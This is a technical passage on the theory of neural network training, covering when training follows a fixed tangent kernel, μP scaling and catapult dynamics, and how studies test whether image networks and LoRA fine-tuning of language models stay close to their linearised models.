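The step moves the weights a distance of η|∇F|, so the relative change of the parameter Jacobian G is at most

η|∇F| ‖H‖ / ‖G‖,

where H is the Hessian of the model and the norms are spectral norms. For the squared loss ½|e|², the gradient is Gᵀe, and its length is roughly ‖G‖|e|. The loss then falls by about 2η‖G‖², while the Jacobian changes by at most η|e|‖H‖. Apart from a factor of 2, the ratio of the second to the first is

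κ = |e| ‖H‖ / ‖G‖²,

with e the initial error. If κ is far below 1, training is linearised.

Take a network with one hidden layer of four units, no activation function and a single training input, x = 1. Its output is

f = (α/2)(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + a₄w₄),

where α is an output multiplier. All the aⱼ start at 1, two of the wⱼ start at 1 and the other two at −1, so the output starts at 0. The target is 1. In this network ‖G‖² = 2α² and ‖H‖ = α/2, which gives κ = 1/(4α). Continuous-time training has an exact solution here, because every sum aⱼ + wⱼ grows by the same factor and every difference aⱼ − wⱼ shrinks by that factor.

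| Multiplier α | κ | Distance the weights move | Growth of the kernel in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0071 | 0.0012% |

A small κ is sufficient for linearised training but not necessary, because the Hessian norm measures curvature in the direction where it is largest, and the weights may never move in that direction. For example, the model f = θ₁ + 100θ₂², started at θ₂ = 0, has κ = 200|e|, but its gradient in θ₂ is zero, so θ₂ never moves and training is exactly linear.

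### What a large multiplier does

Multiplying the output by α has this effect only if the output starts near zero. Otherwise, the multiplier also enlarges the initial error. For example, if the four-unit network's unscaled output started at 0.6, with the same gradient and curvature, κ would be 0.10 for α = 1 and 0.15 for α = 100. The usual remedy is to subtract the initial output and train α(f − f₀). *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) also divides the learning rate by α², because the multiplier makes the kernel α² times as large and training would otherwise be too fast.

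With these two adjustments, Chizat and colleagues prove that over any fixed training time the weights move a distance of order 1/α. The outputs of the network and its linearised model also differ by order 1/α, and their weights by only 1/α². The theorem covers any model with a smooth enough dependence on its parameters, whatever its width. For the squared loss they bound the output gap, relative to the initial error, by

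K²κ,

where K is roughly the number of gradient steps of the largest safe size, and κ contains bounds on the first and second derivatives near the starting point. For the four-unit network with α = 100, the bound after ten steps is 25 percent, which is very loose. If the loss is strongly convex and the model can fit any small change of its outputs, the 1/α bounds on the weights' movement and the output gap hold for the whole of training.

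Larger initial weights can replace the multiplier. Multiplying every weight of a ReLU network without biases by t multiplies its output by t^(L+1). With four hidden layers, doubling the weights is therefore equivalent to setting α = 32.

### The experiments of Chizat and colleagues

The first experiments trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer to reproduce the outputs of a similar network with three hidden units. With 100 inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 hidden units, the test loss increased with the size of the initial weights until it reached that of the linearised model. In wide networks, dividing the output by √n, where n is the width, led to linearised training and poor test results, while dividing by n kept the test error relatively close to zero.

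The 2019 version of the paper adds convolutional networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Increasing α from 1 to 10⁷ in a standard network, VGG-11, lowered its accuracy until it levelled off. In a second test, the authors gave VGG-11 eight times its usual number of channels and a residual network seven times, and trained each with α = 1 and with α = 10⁷:

| Network | Standard, training images | Standard, test images | Linearised, training images | Linearised, test images |
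|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 99.9% | 89.7% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide residual network | 99.4% | 91.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks did not even fit the training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linear problem, in which much of the error shrinks very slowly. The gap of about 30 percentage points therefore reflects both slow optimisation and the absence of feature learning. Other methods with fixed features did much better, at 82 to 84 percent, and Chizat and colleagues cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4 percent. The experiment is good evidence that these particular networks owed their accuracy to nonlinear training, but it doesn't establish the best accuracy that linear methods can reach.

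### Scaling or curvature?

Chizat and colleagues conclude that linearised training comes from a choice of scaling, often implicit, and is not specific to neural networks. Liu and colleagues object that this does not explain why ordinary wide networks have a constant kernel. They separate κ into the initial error |e| and the relative curvature ‖H‖/‖G‖². Fitting αf to the label y is equivalent to fitting f to y/α, so a large multiplier works by making the error small compared with the scale of the model. Jacot and colleagues do not shrink the labels, and their networks have initial output and initial error of order 1. These networks satisfy the criterion because their relative curvature is of order 1/√n.

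Scaling explains cases that vanishing curvature cannot. In the earlier example of a wide network with a tanh output, training to a target of 0.76 lowered the kernel by 82 percent. If we multiply the tanh by 10 and keep the same target, the tanh itself only has to reach 0.076, and the kernel falls by 1.2 percent.

The small curvature of a wide network nevertheless depends on a choice of scale. To see this, extend the linear example to n hidden units with random weights of variance 1:

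f = (α/√n) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ.

For large n, the gradient has squared length 2α² and the Hessian has norm α/√n, so

κ = |e| / (2α√n).

Widening the network reduces κ when α = 1, as in the NTK parameterisation, but doesn't affect κ when α = 1/√n. Liu and colleagues are right that a standard wide network is nearly linear because its curvature is small, rather than because its initial error is small. But the curvature is small only because the standard normalisation divides the output by √n instead of n, and in that sense Chizat and colleagues are also right about scaling.

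Experiments with deep networks support the combined rule. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) varied both the multiplier and the width. Once shifted and rescaled, the test-error curves for different widths collapsed onto one another when plotted against α√n. When α√n exceeded about 1,000, the error approached that of the frozen initial kernel. *Perspective* (2020), a review by physicists, briefly explains the rule. The output's derivative with respect to a hidden preactivation is of order α/√n, and fitting the data moves that preactivation by order 1/(α√n). The linear approximation fails when this movement is of order 1, which happens when α is of order 1/√n.

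### How far a hidden unit moves

With α = 1/√n, the prefactor of the output is 1/n, which is called mean-field normalisation. The exact solution of the linear example shows how it differs from the NTK normalisation, 1/√n. Suppose that the output starts at 0 and has to reach 1. Training then multiplies the kernel by

√(1 + 1/(α²n)).

| Width n | Typical movement of a hidden unit, 1/√n | Growth of the kernel, 1/√n | Typical movement of a hidden unit, 1/n | Growth of the kernel, 1/n |
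|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.5% | 0.47 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.005% | 0.47 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00005% | 0.47 | 41% |

The hidden units typically start with size 1. Under the NTK normalisation, their contributions to the initial output largely cancel because the weights have random signs, but a gradient step moves all the units so that their contributions add up, and each unit needs to move only a little. Under the mean-field normalisation, the output changes by only the average of the units' contributions even when all n units move together, so each unit has to move a distance of order 1.

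The mean-field kernel starts at 2/n in this example, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to n. The initial output is of order 1/√n and vanishes as n goes to infinity. In that limit, a deterministic equation describes how the distribution of the units' weights changes during training.

### Yang and Hu's classification

Extending this to deep networks is harder, because shrinking all the weights in the same way can leave the network stuck at its initialisation. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) considers every parameterisation in which powers of the width n set the scales. The weights of layer l are n^(−aₗ) times trainable parameters with initial variance n^(−2bₗ), and the learning rate is ηn^(−c), where aₗ, bₗ and c are fixed exponents.

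They call such a parameterisation stable if the hidden activations start at order 1 and neither they nor the outputs blow up during training. The change in the last hidden layer's activations is then of order n^(−r) per unit, with

r = min(a_{L+1} + b_{L+1}, 2a_{L+1} + c) + c − 1 + minₗ(2aₗ + [l = 1]).

The last minimum runs over the hidden layers, and the bracket equals 1 for the first layer and 0 for the others. The NTK parameterisation has aₗ = ½ in every layer after the first and all other exponents zero, so r = ½ + 0 − 1 + 1 = ½, which corresponds to movement of order 1/√n.

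Yang and Hu prove that every stable parameterisation in which the outputs change during training has one of two limits. The hidden features change during training if r = 0, and the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel if r > 0. Their theorem covers tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. The result can fail for other activation functions. For example, a linear network with one hidden layer, of which only the first layer is trained, has both changing features and a fixed kernel.

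Both the NTK parameterisation and the standard one with a learning rate of order 1/n have r = ½. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, has r = 0 and allows every layer to change as much as stability permits. Converting the exponents into the initial variance of the actual weights and the learning rate that acts on them gives the following scales for plain gradient descent:

| Parameterisation | Input layer: variance, rate | Hidden layers: variance, rate | Output layer: variance, rate |
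|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, rate 1/n | 1, 1/n | 1/n, 1/n | 1/n, 1/n |
| NTK | 1, 1 | 1/n, 1/n | 1/n, 1/n |
| Maximal update | 1, n | 1/n, 1 | 1/n², 1/n |

Compared with the NTK parameterisation, μP starts the output weights √n times smaller and uses a learning rate n times larger in the layers below them. After one step, a hidden unit's preactivation changes by the learning rate times the gradient at that unit times the sum of n squared activations in the layer below. This change is of order (1/n) · (1/√n) · n = 1/√n with NTK scales and 1 · (1/n) · n = 1 in μP.

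We can do the same calculation with spectral norms. The initial matrix between two hidden layers has a spectral norm of order 1. One step on a single example adds a rank-one matrix with a spectral norm of order 1/√n under the NTK parameterisation and of order 1 in μP. *Extending μP* (2026) uses spectral conditions to adapt μP to other optimisers.

For a single hidden layer, μP is equivalent to mean-field normalisation. In deeper networks, it keeps the usual variance of 1/n for the weights between hidden layers. Yang and Hu note that some earlier mean-field theories allowed a variance of 1/n² for these weights, which keeps the function stuck at its initialisation.

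People often pretrain a network on one task, then replace its output layer and train the new one on the hidden features for another task. In the kernel limit, this pretraining contributes nothing, because the inner products of the hidden features, divided by n, are the same as at random initialisation. Yang and Hu computed the feature-learning limit exactly for two tasks, word analogies and learning to recognise handwritten characters from a few examples. This limit outperformed both the kernel limits and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as their width grew.

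### Maximal update parameterisation in practice

Practitioners value μP mainly because the best learning rate hardly changes with width, so they can tune it on a small model. According to *σTransfer* (2026), Yang and colleagues reused the settings of a model with 40 million parameters for one with 6.7 billion, and the search took about 7 percent as much compute as one pretraining run. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that later studies covered models with up to 10 billion parameters and extended the theory to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models.

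Hayou (2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate transfers across widths, in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*. The proof applies to deep networks without activation functions, in which the input and output layers stay fixed and gradient descent trains the M matrices between them. After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. For every j above 1, the coefficient of ηʲ shrinks like n^(−(j−1)/2), where n is the width, so the output becomes linear in η as n grows. For one example whose input coordinates have a mean square of 1, this limiting output equals the label at η = 1/M. The best learning rate at finite width differs from 1/M by order 1/√n. Hayou also proves that the best learning rate for any later step converges to a positive constant as n grows.

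Under the standard parameterisation, the best learning rate instead shrinks to zero. (Hayou states that it diverges under the NTK parameterisation. With the prefactors used here, it stays of order 1: for a single example, the best first step has η = 1/Θ(x, x).)

The transfer is less complete in large training runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent findings that it works mainly early in training, and that extending it requires adjusting the weight decay. Hayou also notes mixed results for language and diffusion models. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) proves global convergence in μP for infinitely wide networks of any fixed depth, so a network can reach the lowest loss even if its features keep changing.

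A network can still be more or less lazy within μP, because the output multiplier remains a free constant. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) divides the output by a number γ, so a large γ corresponds to a small α. The best learning rate grows like γ² when γ is small and like γ^(2/D) when γ is large, where D is the number of weight layers. In a linear network, the growth is slower at large γ because the product of the weights must become γ times larger to reach the target, so each layer grows by a factor of γ^(1/D). The kernel is then proportional to γ^(−2/D), and the stable learning rate to its inverse. In experiments where every example was new, networks often performed best at large γ.

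### Learning rates above the stability threshold

A network in the NTK parameterisation can also leave the linearised regime if its learning rate η exceeds 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the kernel's top eigenvalue. Above this threshold, the linearised model overshoots by more at every step and diverges. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) found that the real network can still converge, by a process the paper calls the catapult mechanism.

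Their simplest model is the linear example with α = 1 and a target of 0. The output f and the kernel λ then obey two exact equations:

f_{t+1} = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λ_{t+1} = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4).

As n goes to infinity with the number of steps fixed, the 1/n terms vanish and the kernel is constant. In a finite network with η between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output first grows exponentially. When it reaches order √n, the term fₜ²/n is no longer small. The bracket in the second equation is negative, so the kernel falls. Once the kernel is below 2/η, the output can shrink.

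Here are the values for n = 10,000 and η = 1.5, starting from f = 1 and λ = 2:

| Step | Output f | Loss ½f² | Kernel λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −8.0 | 32 | 2.00 |
| 5 | −30 | 462 | 1.95 |
| 7 | −57 | 1,609 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 10 | 52 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 11 | 0.18 |
| End of training | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The loss rises more than 3,000-fold before it falls, and the kernel ends at less than a tenth of its initial value. If η exceeds 4/λ₀, the bracket is positive, so the kernel grows and training diverges.

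The output doubles at nearly every early step, so it needs about log₂ √n steps to reach order √n, which is 7 at this width and only 13 at a width of 100 million. Greater width therefore delays the departure from the linearised path only slightly. This is consistent with the theorem of Lee and colleagues, which requires a learning rate below the threshold, and with that of Yang and Hu, which applies to a fixed number of steps as the width grows.

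Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks trained with squared loss, including a ReLU network with three hidden layers and a wide residual network. The kernel's top eigenvalue stayed constant for η below 2/λ₀ and fell below 2/η for larger learning rates. The initial rise in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. ReLU networks tolerated learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the linear model's limit of 4/λ₀, a difference that Lewkowycz and colleagues could not fully explain.

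For a fixed number of steps, test accuracy was always best above the threshold, but this comparison favours large learning rates because they move the weights further per step. When the product of learning rate and steps was fixed instead, and the rate was lowered at the end, the residual network still did best above the threshold, but a plain convolutional network did equally well on both sides. So the catapult may help a network to generalise, but not in every architecture.

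Training can become nearly linear again after the kernel has fallen. When a ReLU network with one hidden layer was linearised a second time after ten steps, the new linearised model matched the network's accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀.

*Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (Meltzer and Liu, 2023) proves that the mechanism exists in models quadratic in their weights and in two-layer homogeneous networks. For a certain range of learning rates, the norm of the weights decreases whenever the loss becomes large. With many training examples, only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed 2/η become unstable. *Catapults in SGD* (2023) shows this for two five-layer networks, where the part of the loss in the top five directions spiked while the rest fell almost monotonically.

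The kernel's top eigenvalue need not fall when a network leaves the linearised regime. *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep neural networks* (2023) tracked the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, which in a wide network is close to that of the kernel. This eigenvalue decreased early in training when the output scale was in the linearised range. At smaller output scales, in the feature-learning range, it tended to rise until it oscillated around the stability threshold.

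### Single examples and cross-entropy

Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can trigger the catapult even if full-batch training is stable. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse the linear model above when every step uses one randomly chosen input s with label 0. The step multiplies the output by about 1 − ηλs². Over many steps, the logarithm of |f| is therefore a random walk with the average drift

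E log|1 − ηλs²|.

If the drift is positive, a large spike is almost certain. If it is negative but some inputs have ηλs² > 2, a spike is still possible, and its probability falls only polynomially as the width grows.

Suppose that ηλ = 3 and the two training inputs have squares of 1 and 0.1. Their factors have absolute values of 2 and 0.7, so the drift is +0.17 if both inputs are equally likely to be sampled. A spike will almost certainly occur, although full-batch training would be stable with a factor of −0.65. If the second square is 0.3 instead, its factor is 0.1 and the drift is −0.80. The probability of a large spike then falls roughly like n^(−0.45). Gess and Heydecker also prove that a large fall in the kernel without such a spike is exponentially unlikely, so training in this model almost never leaves the linearised regime without one.

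In practice, networks in the standard parameterisation learn features, although theory predicts a fixed kernel at the stable learning rates of order 1/n. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that this happens because their width is finite and their step sizes are larger than the infinite-width theory allows. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found that the best learning rate often shrinks only like 1/√n. Widening a network from 1,000 to 10,000 units then lowers the best rate by a factor of about 3 instead of 10. Their analysis of the two-layer linear model rules out the catapult as the explanation for feature learning, because in the standard parameterisation it still requires a learning rate of order 1/n.

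Haas and colleagues trace the difference to the loss function. With a learning rate of order 1/√n, one step changes the outputs by order √n. Under squared loss, the error grows with the outputs and makes the next step larger, so training diverges. The error stays bounded under cross-entropy however large the outputs become, so activations and gradients stay stable, and the hidden layers change by order 1 at any width. Yang and Hu's classification excludes this case because it requires bounded outputs. In experiments with fully connected networks and small language models, Haas and colleagues confirmed that the outputs grow with width at the best learning rates under cross-entropy while training remains stable.

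## Testing for the linearised regime in real networks

The theorems on linearised training require widths that practical networks don't reach, but some networks of ordinary width still train almost linearly. Researchers have to measure whether a particular network does. They use four tests, which can give conflicting results because they measure different things.

### Four tests

The most direct test is to train the linearised model alongside the network, on the same data and with the same learning rate, and compare their outputs. A program can evaluate f(θ₀) + G(θ − θ₀) without storing the parameter Jacobian G, because multiplying G by a vector takes about as much computation as a few ordinary passes through the network. The test therefore takes a small multiple of the computation of normal training. Both models start with the same outputs, so their difference is tiny after a few steps in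 any network. Dividing this difference by the distance the outputs have moved makes it more informative. The comparison can miss disagreements on inputs outside the test set and, if made only at the end, differences earlier in training.

A second test computes the kernel matrix on a set of examples before and after training. With Frobenius norms, the change in size is the ratio s = ‖Θ_t‖/‖Θ₀‖, and the change in direction is the cosine similarity

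c = tr(Θ_tΘ₀) / (‖Θ_t‖ ‖Θ₀‖),

which is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. The two together give the relative change of the kernel:

‖Θ_t − Θ₀‖ / ‖Θ₀‖ = √(1 + s² − 2sc).

Computing G takes one backward pass for every example and output. For 1,000 images and the ten-output network described at the beginning, which has 2.8 million parameters, G has 28 billion entries and takes up 112 gigabytes in single precision. In practice, researchers compute the kernel in blocks or on a few dozen examples.

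The cosine between the kernel matrices before and after training mostly reflects their large eigenvalues. Suppose a kernel matrix has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and training raises the smaller one to 0.5 without changing the eigenvectors. The cosine is then 0.9992, although the network now learns five times as fast along the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue.

The third test compares the network's test accuracy with that of kernel regression on the initial kernel, which gives the linearised model's predictions after unlimited training on squared loss. For 50,000 images, the limiting kernel has 2.5 billion entries, and the work of solving the equations grows with the cube of the number of images. The empirical kernel of a ten-class network needs 100 times as much memory. The test is not conclusive, because two models can make different predictions and still have the same accuracy. A difference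 in accuracy could also arise in the linearised regime if training stopped before the slow directions converged.

One can repeat any of these measurements at several widths n. The theory for squared loss bounds the gap by order 1/√n, so quadrupling the width should roughly halve it. Comparing widths is the only way to tell whether a gap is an effect of finite width. This takes a lot of compute, because a network four times as wide has 16 times as many weights between its hidden layers. The learning rate must also follow the scaling of the parameterisation. The test is rarely possible for pre-trained models, because they come in only a few widths and models of different widths usually differ in depth as well.

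### A kernel that doubles in size

Suppose that the kernel changes only in size, so that Θ_t = a(t)Θ₀ for some positive factor a(t). The error then obeys

de/dt = −η a(t) Θ₀e.

If we define a new time variable u as η times the integral of a(t), this becomes de/du = −Θ₀e. The network passes through exactly the same outputs as its linearised model, but reaches them sooner.

The earlier problem has two training examples with targets 1 and 0, and a kernel matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. We let the factor a grow from 1 to 2 as a = 2 − e^(−τ), where τ = ηt.

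| τ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel relative to the start | 1 | 1.39 | 1.63 | 1.86 | 1.99 |
| f(x₁), network | 0 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| f(x₁), linearised | 0 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.997 |
| f(x₂), network | 0 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.000 |
| f(x₂), linearised | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

The kernel doubles, so its relative change is 100 percent, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel is exactly 1. The outputs during training differ by about 0.07 at τ = 1, and this difference disappears by the end. Kernel regression does not reveal the doubling, because the final predictions agree at every input, including the midpoint between the two examples, where they are 0.54. Repeating the measurement at larger widths would show whether the doubling fades.

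The doubling still matters in practice. If training stops at a fixed time, the network will have fitted more of the data than its linearised model has. When training takes discrete steps, doubling the kernel also halves the largest stable learning rate, here from 0.67 to 0.33.

### Three claims about the kernel

A paper's claim that training is linearised needs different evidence depending on whether it means that the kernel stays constant, that the linearised model predicts the network's outputs, or that the initial kernel is useful for ranking training examples or layers.

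If the kernel stays nearly constant during training, it predicts the outputs accurately for a limited training time. Accurate predictions don't require a nearly constant kernel, since the doubling kernel above changes by 100 percent and still gives the right final outputs. A kernel can be useful for ranking without either property, because it only has to show which of two examples will help more, even if the predicted size of the effect is wrong. A constant kernel can also be useless for ranking. For example, in an extremely deep critical ReLU network of infinite width, the kernel takes the same value for every pair of different inputs.

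### Networks trained from scratch

A small experiment from November 2026 agrees with the theory. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) trained only the biases of networks with one hidden layer. The kernel for two inputs is then, up to a constant, the fraction of hidden units active for both. By counting the units that switch on or off, as Du and colleagues did, they prove that the kernel changes by at most order 1/√n over a fixed training time.

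The experiment used 30 training points on a sphere in five dimensions, a smooth target function and 3,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent. The change in the kernel shrank like 1/√n as the width n grew. Between widths 256 and 16,384, the difference between the network and the fixed linear predictor fell from 17 percent to 1.5 percent, close to the 2.1 percent that 1/√n scaling would give. The conditions were ideal, though, with squared loss, little data and a step size of half the stability limit.

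Cross-entropy changes the outcome even on a small problem. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) trained fully connected networks on six points on a circle. At initialisation, the kernel became steadier as the width rose from 200 to 2,000. During training at width 2,000, it kept moving further from its starting value.

The best-known earlier measurement on practical image classifiers is from 2020, when Fort and colleagues found that the kernel's direction changes quickly in the first few epochs and much more slowly afterwards. Switching to the linearised model after this first phase performed about as well as continuing ordinary training at a small learning rate. They concluded that training starts nonlinear and becomes approximately linear.

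*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated these measurements on three convolutional networks, ResNet-20, VGG-16 and LeNet, using the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It defined the distance between two kernels as 1 − c. The distance between nearby checkpoints was large for about the first 2,000 steps and then fell, as in the earlier work, but not to zero. The distance from the kernels at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps to later kernels first rose and then levelled off. The kernel thus kept changing, but stayed within a narrow cone of directions.

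Such a cone could arise if every kernel were a fixed matrix plus a deviation, with the deviations perpendicular to this matrix and to one another, and each 0.3 times as long as the matrix. The cosine between any two kernels would then be 1/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.92, whether the checkpoints were 10 or 5,000 steps apart. Kernel velocity is the distance divided by the number of steps, so it would be 500 times smaller for the pair 5,000 steps apart. A low velocity over long intervals is therefore weak evidence that the kernel has stopped moving.

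The movement inside the cone seems to help. Zhou and colleagues trained networks normally for t steps, then trained the linearised model for the rest of the 10,000 steps. Test accuracy generally rose with t, particularly beyond t = 2,000. This need not contradict the 2020 result, which compared linearised training with ordinary training at a small learning rate, so some of the later benefit may come from larger steps. Zhou and colleagues also report a counterexample to the two phases, in which the kernel kept evolving with no clear division.

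Training also gives the kernel a structure that depends on the labels. Seleznova and Kutyniok found that the largest entries of the initial kernel matrix lie on the diagonal, while training outside the linearised regime produces blocks of large entries for examples of the same class. The cosine similarity between the initial and trained kernels can make this change look small. For example, an initial kernel for two classes of two examples each might have entries of 1 on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere. If training raises the entries between different examples of the same class to 0.8, the cosine similarity is still 0.92, although the kernel now clearly separates the classes.

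Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, compared the kernel's eigenvalues before and after training. They used the effective dimension from ridge regression,

Σⱼ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))²,

where μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on the weights. This sum roughly counts the eigenvalues that are large compared with λ. It was much lower after training than at initialisation, so the initial kernel is a poor description of the trained network's complexity.

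The effective dimension can't separate size from direction, because it also falls if every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor. For example, an eigenvalue equal to λ contributes ¼ to the sum, and one equal to λ/2 contributes ⅑. The penalty in this study pulled the weights towards zero rather than towards their initial values, which the stability theorems don't cover.

### Accuracy gaps and how to read them

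Chizat and colleagues found a gap of about 30 percentage points on CIFAR-10 between wide convolutional networks and their linearised versions. Slow optimisation caused part of this gap. More recent results on image reconstruction show that such a gap can depend strongly on training time and on how quality is measured.

In *Kernel Reboot*, Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026) used networks with five hidden layers of width 256. Each network learns a single image, taking a pixel's coordinates as input and returning its colour. The usual measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where an increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is ten times smaller.

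| Task | Network after 1,000 steps | Kernel, 1,000 steps | Kernel, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a fully known flower image | 32.1 dB | 18.9 dB | 101.8 dB |
| Fill a hole, measured on the whole image | 17.1 dB | – | 20.2 dB |
| Fill a hole, measured inside the hole | 9.0 dB | – | 12.1 dB |

After 1,000 steps, the kernel's mean squared error is about 20 times the network's, but with unlimited training time the kernel reproduces the known image almost perfectly (101.8 dB). Comparing the trained network only with this unlimited-time result would suggest that the kernel is far better, even though the network is more accurate after equal training time.

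Inside the hole, the kernel's mean squared error is half the network's. But Mallak and colleagues judged the network's reconstruction better, because it continued the flowers and their texture while the kernel produced a blur with rough edges. Squared error favours a blur when the missing pixels are hard to predict, since a plausible flower in the wrong place counts as a large error. These are single images, so the results don't establish a general ranking, but they show that comparing squared error alone can miss a qualitative difference between the two solutions.

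### Fine-tuning starts from trained weights

Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already been trained on a large body of data. The theorems for random initialisation do not apply, because pre-trained weights are not independent Gaussian variables. The curvature bound on the Taylor error still applies. A pre-trained model may already be close to solving the new task, in which case its weights need to move only a short distance.

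Many researchers fine-tune language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each selected weight matrix W and adds a product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 8, the two factors have far fewer parameters than W. Usually B starts at zero and A starts with random values, so the model's outputs are unchanged at first.

This product is bilinear in A and B, so LoRA is nonlinear in its own parameters even if the model is exactly linear in W. The signal passes through only r numbers between A and B, which is the linear bottleneck that Zhu and colleagues studied. When B = 0, changing A has no first-order effect on the outputs, so the linearised model trains only B.

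We can work out the consequences for a single adapted weight, w₀ + ba, with a = 1 and b = 0 at the start. If the model is linear in this weight, its kernel is proportional to a² + b². Continuous-time gradient descent keeps a² − b² = 1, so after the weight has changed by Δ = ab, the kernel has grown by the factor

√(1 + 4Δ²).

The kernel grows by 2 percent for Δ = 0.1 and doubles for Δ = 0.87. Its direction does not change, because it grows by the same factor for every pair of inputs. In a real model, different layers and directions can grow by different factors, which would also change the kernel's direction.

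### Size and direction in language models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, found roughly this pattern in two language models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. During LoRA fine-tuning on financial sentiment analysis, the size of the kernel changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. They do not attribute the growth to the product BA, so the calculation above is only a possible explanation.

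They also prove that a kernel with a stable direction behaves like a fixed kernel on a different time scale, as in the doubling example, plus an error term. If the cosine is at least 1 − ε, this term is at most

√(2ε)/(1 − ε)

times the learning rate, the Frobenius norm of the initial kernel and the length of the loss gradient. For a cosine of 0.99 the fraction is 0.14. An error of 14 percent of the kernel's norm matters little in the dominant direction, but it can exceed the smallest eigenvalues many times over. The result therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning preserves the main directions of the kernel, without establishing that the linearised model predicts every output.

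### Does the linearised model predict the outputs?

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tested the outputs directly. They applied LoRA with r = 8 to RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, and penalised the squared distance from the pre-trained weights with strength λ. The penalty acts on each parameter only when it would not oppose the current decrease in the loss. The tasks were CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive.

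| Task | λ | Distance moved by the weights | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A penalty of λ = 10 kept the weights much closer to their starting point and barely reduced accuracy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that regularised fine-tuning stays close to its linearised counterpart, but their results support a weaker conclusion. On SST-2, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and linearised models, which measures how much their predicted probabilities differ, was close to 0.49 at λ = 10 and slightly higher without a penalty. A divergence of 0.49 is what separates a model that is 95 percent sure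 of a class from one that gives it 50 percent.

The gap also shrank much less than a Taylor expansion suggests. If it came only from the second-order term, it would scale with the squared distance, so raising λ from 0 to 10 would reduce it about 7-fold on CoLA and 56-fold on SST-2. The measured reductions were 1.3-fold and 1.2-fold. Most of the gap must therefore have another source. For example, the network and the linearised model may have followed different paths through weight space.

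The paper's theorem compares a network trained with the penalty to a linearised model trained without it, so its bound does not vanish even when the network is exactly linear. The bound also grows in proportion to training time. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues train both models with the penalty, and their bound for wide random networks holds for all times.

Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover it. They also note that Malladi and colleagues, who extended kernel theory to prompt-based fine-tuning in 2023, found that linearised behaviour does not always appear. In that theory, a meaningful prompt matters because it makes the new task similar to what the model learned in pre-training.

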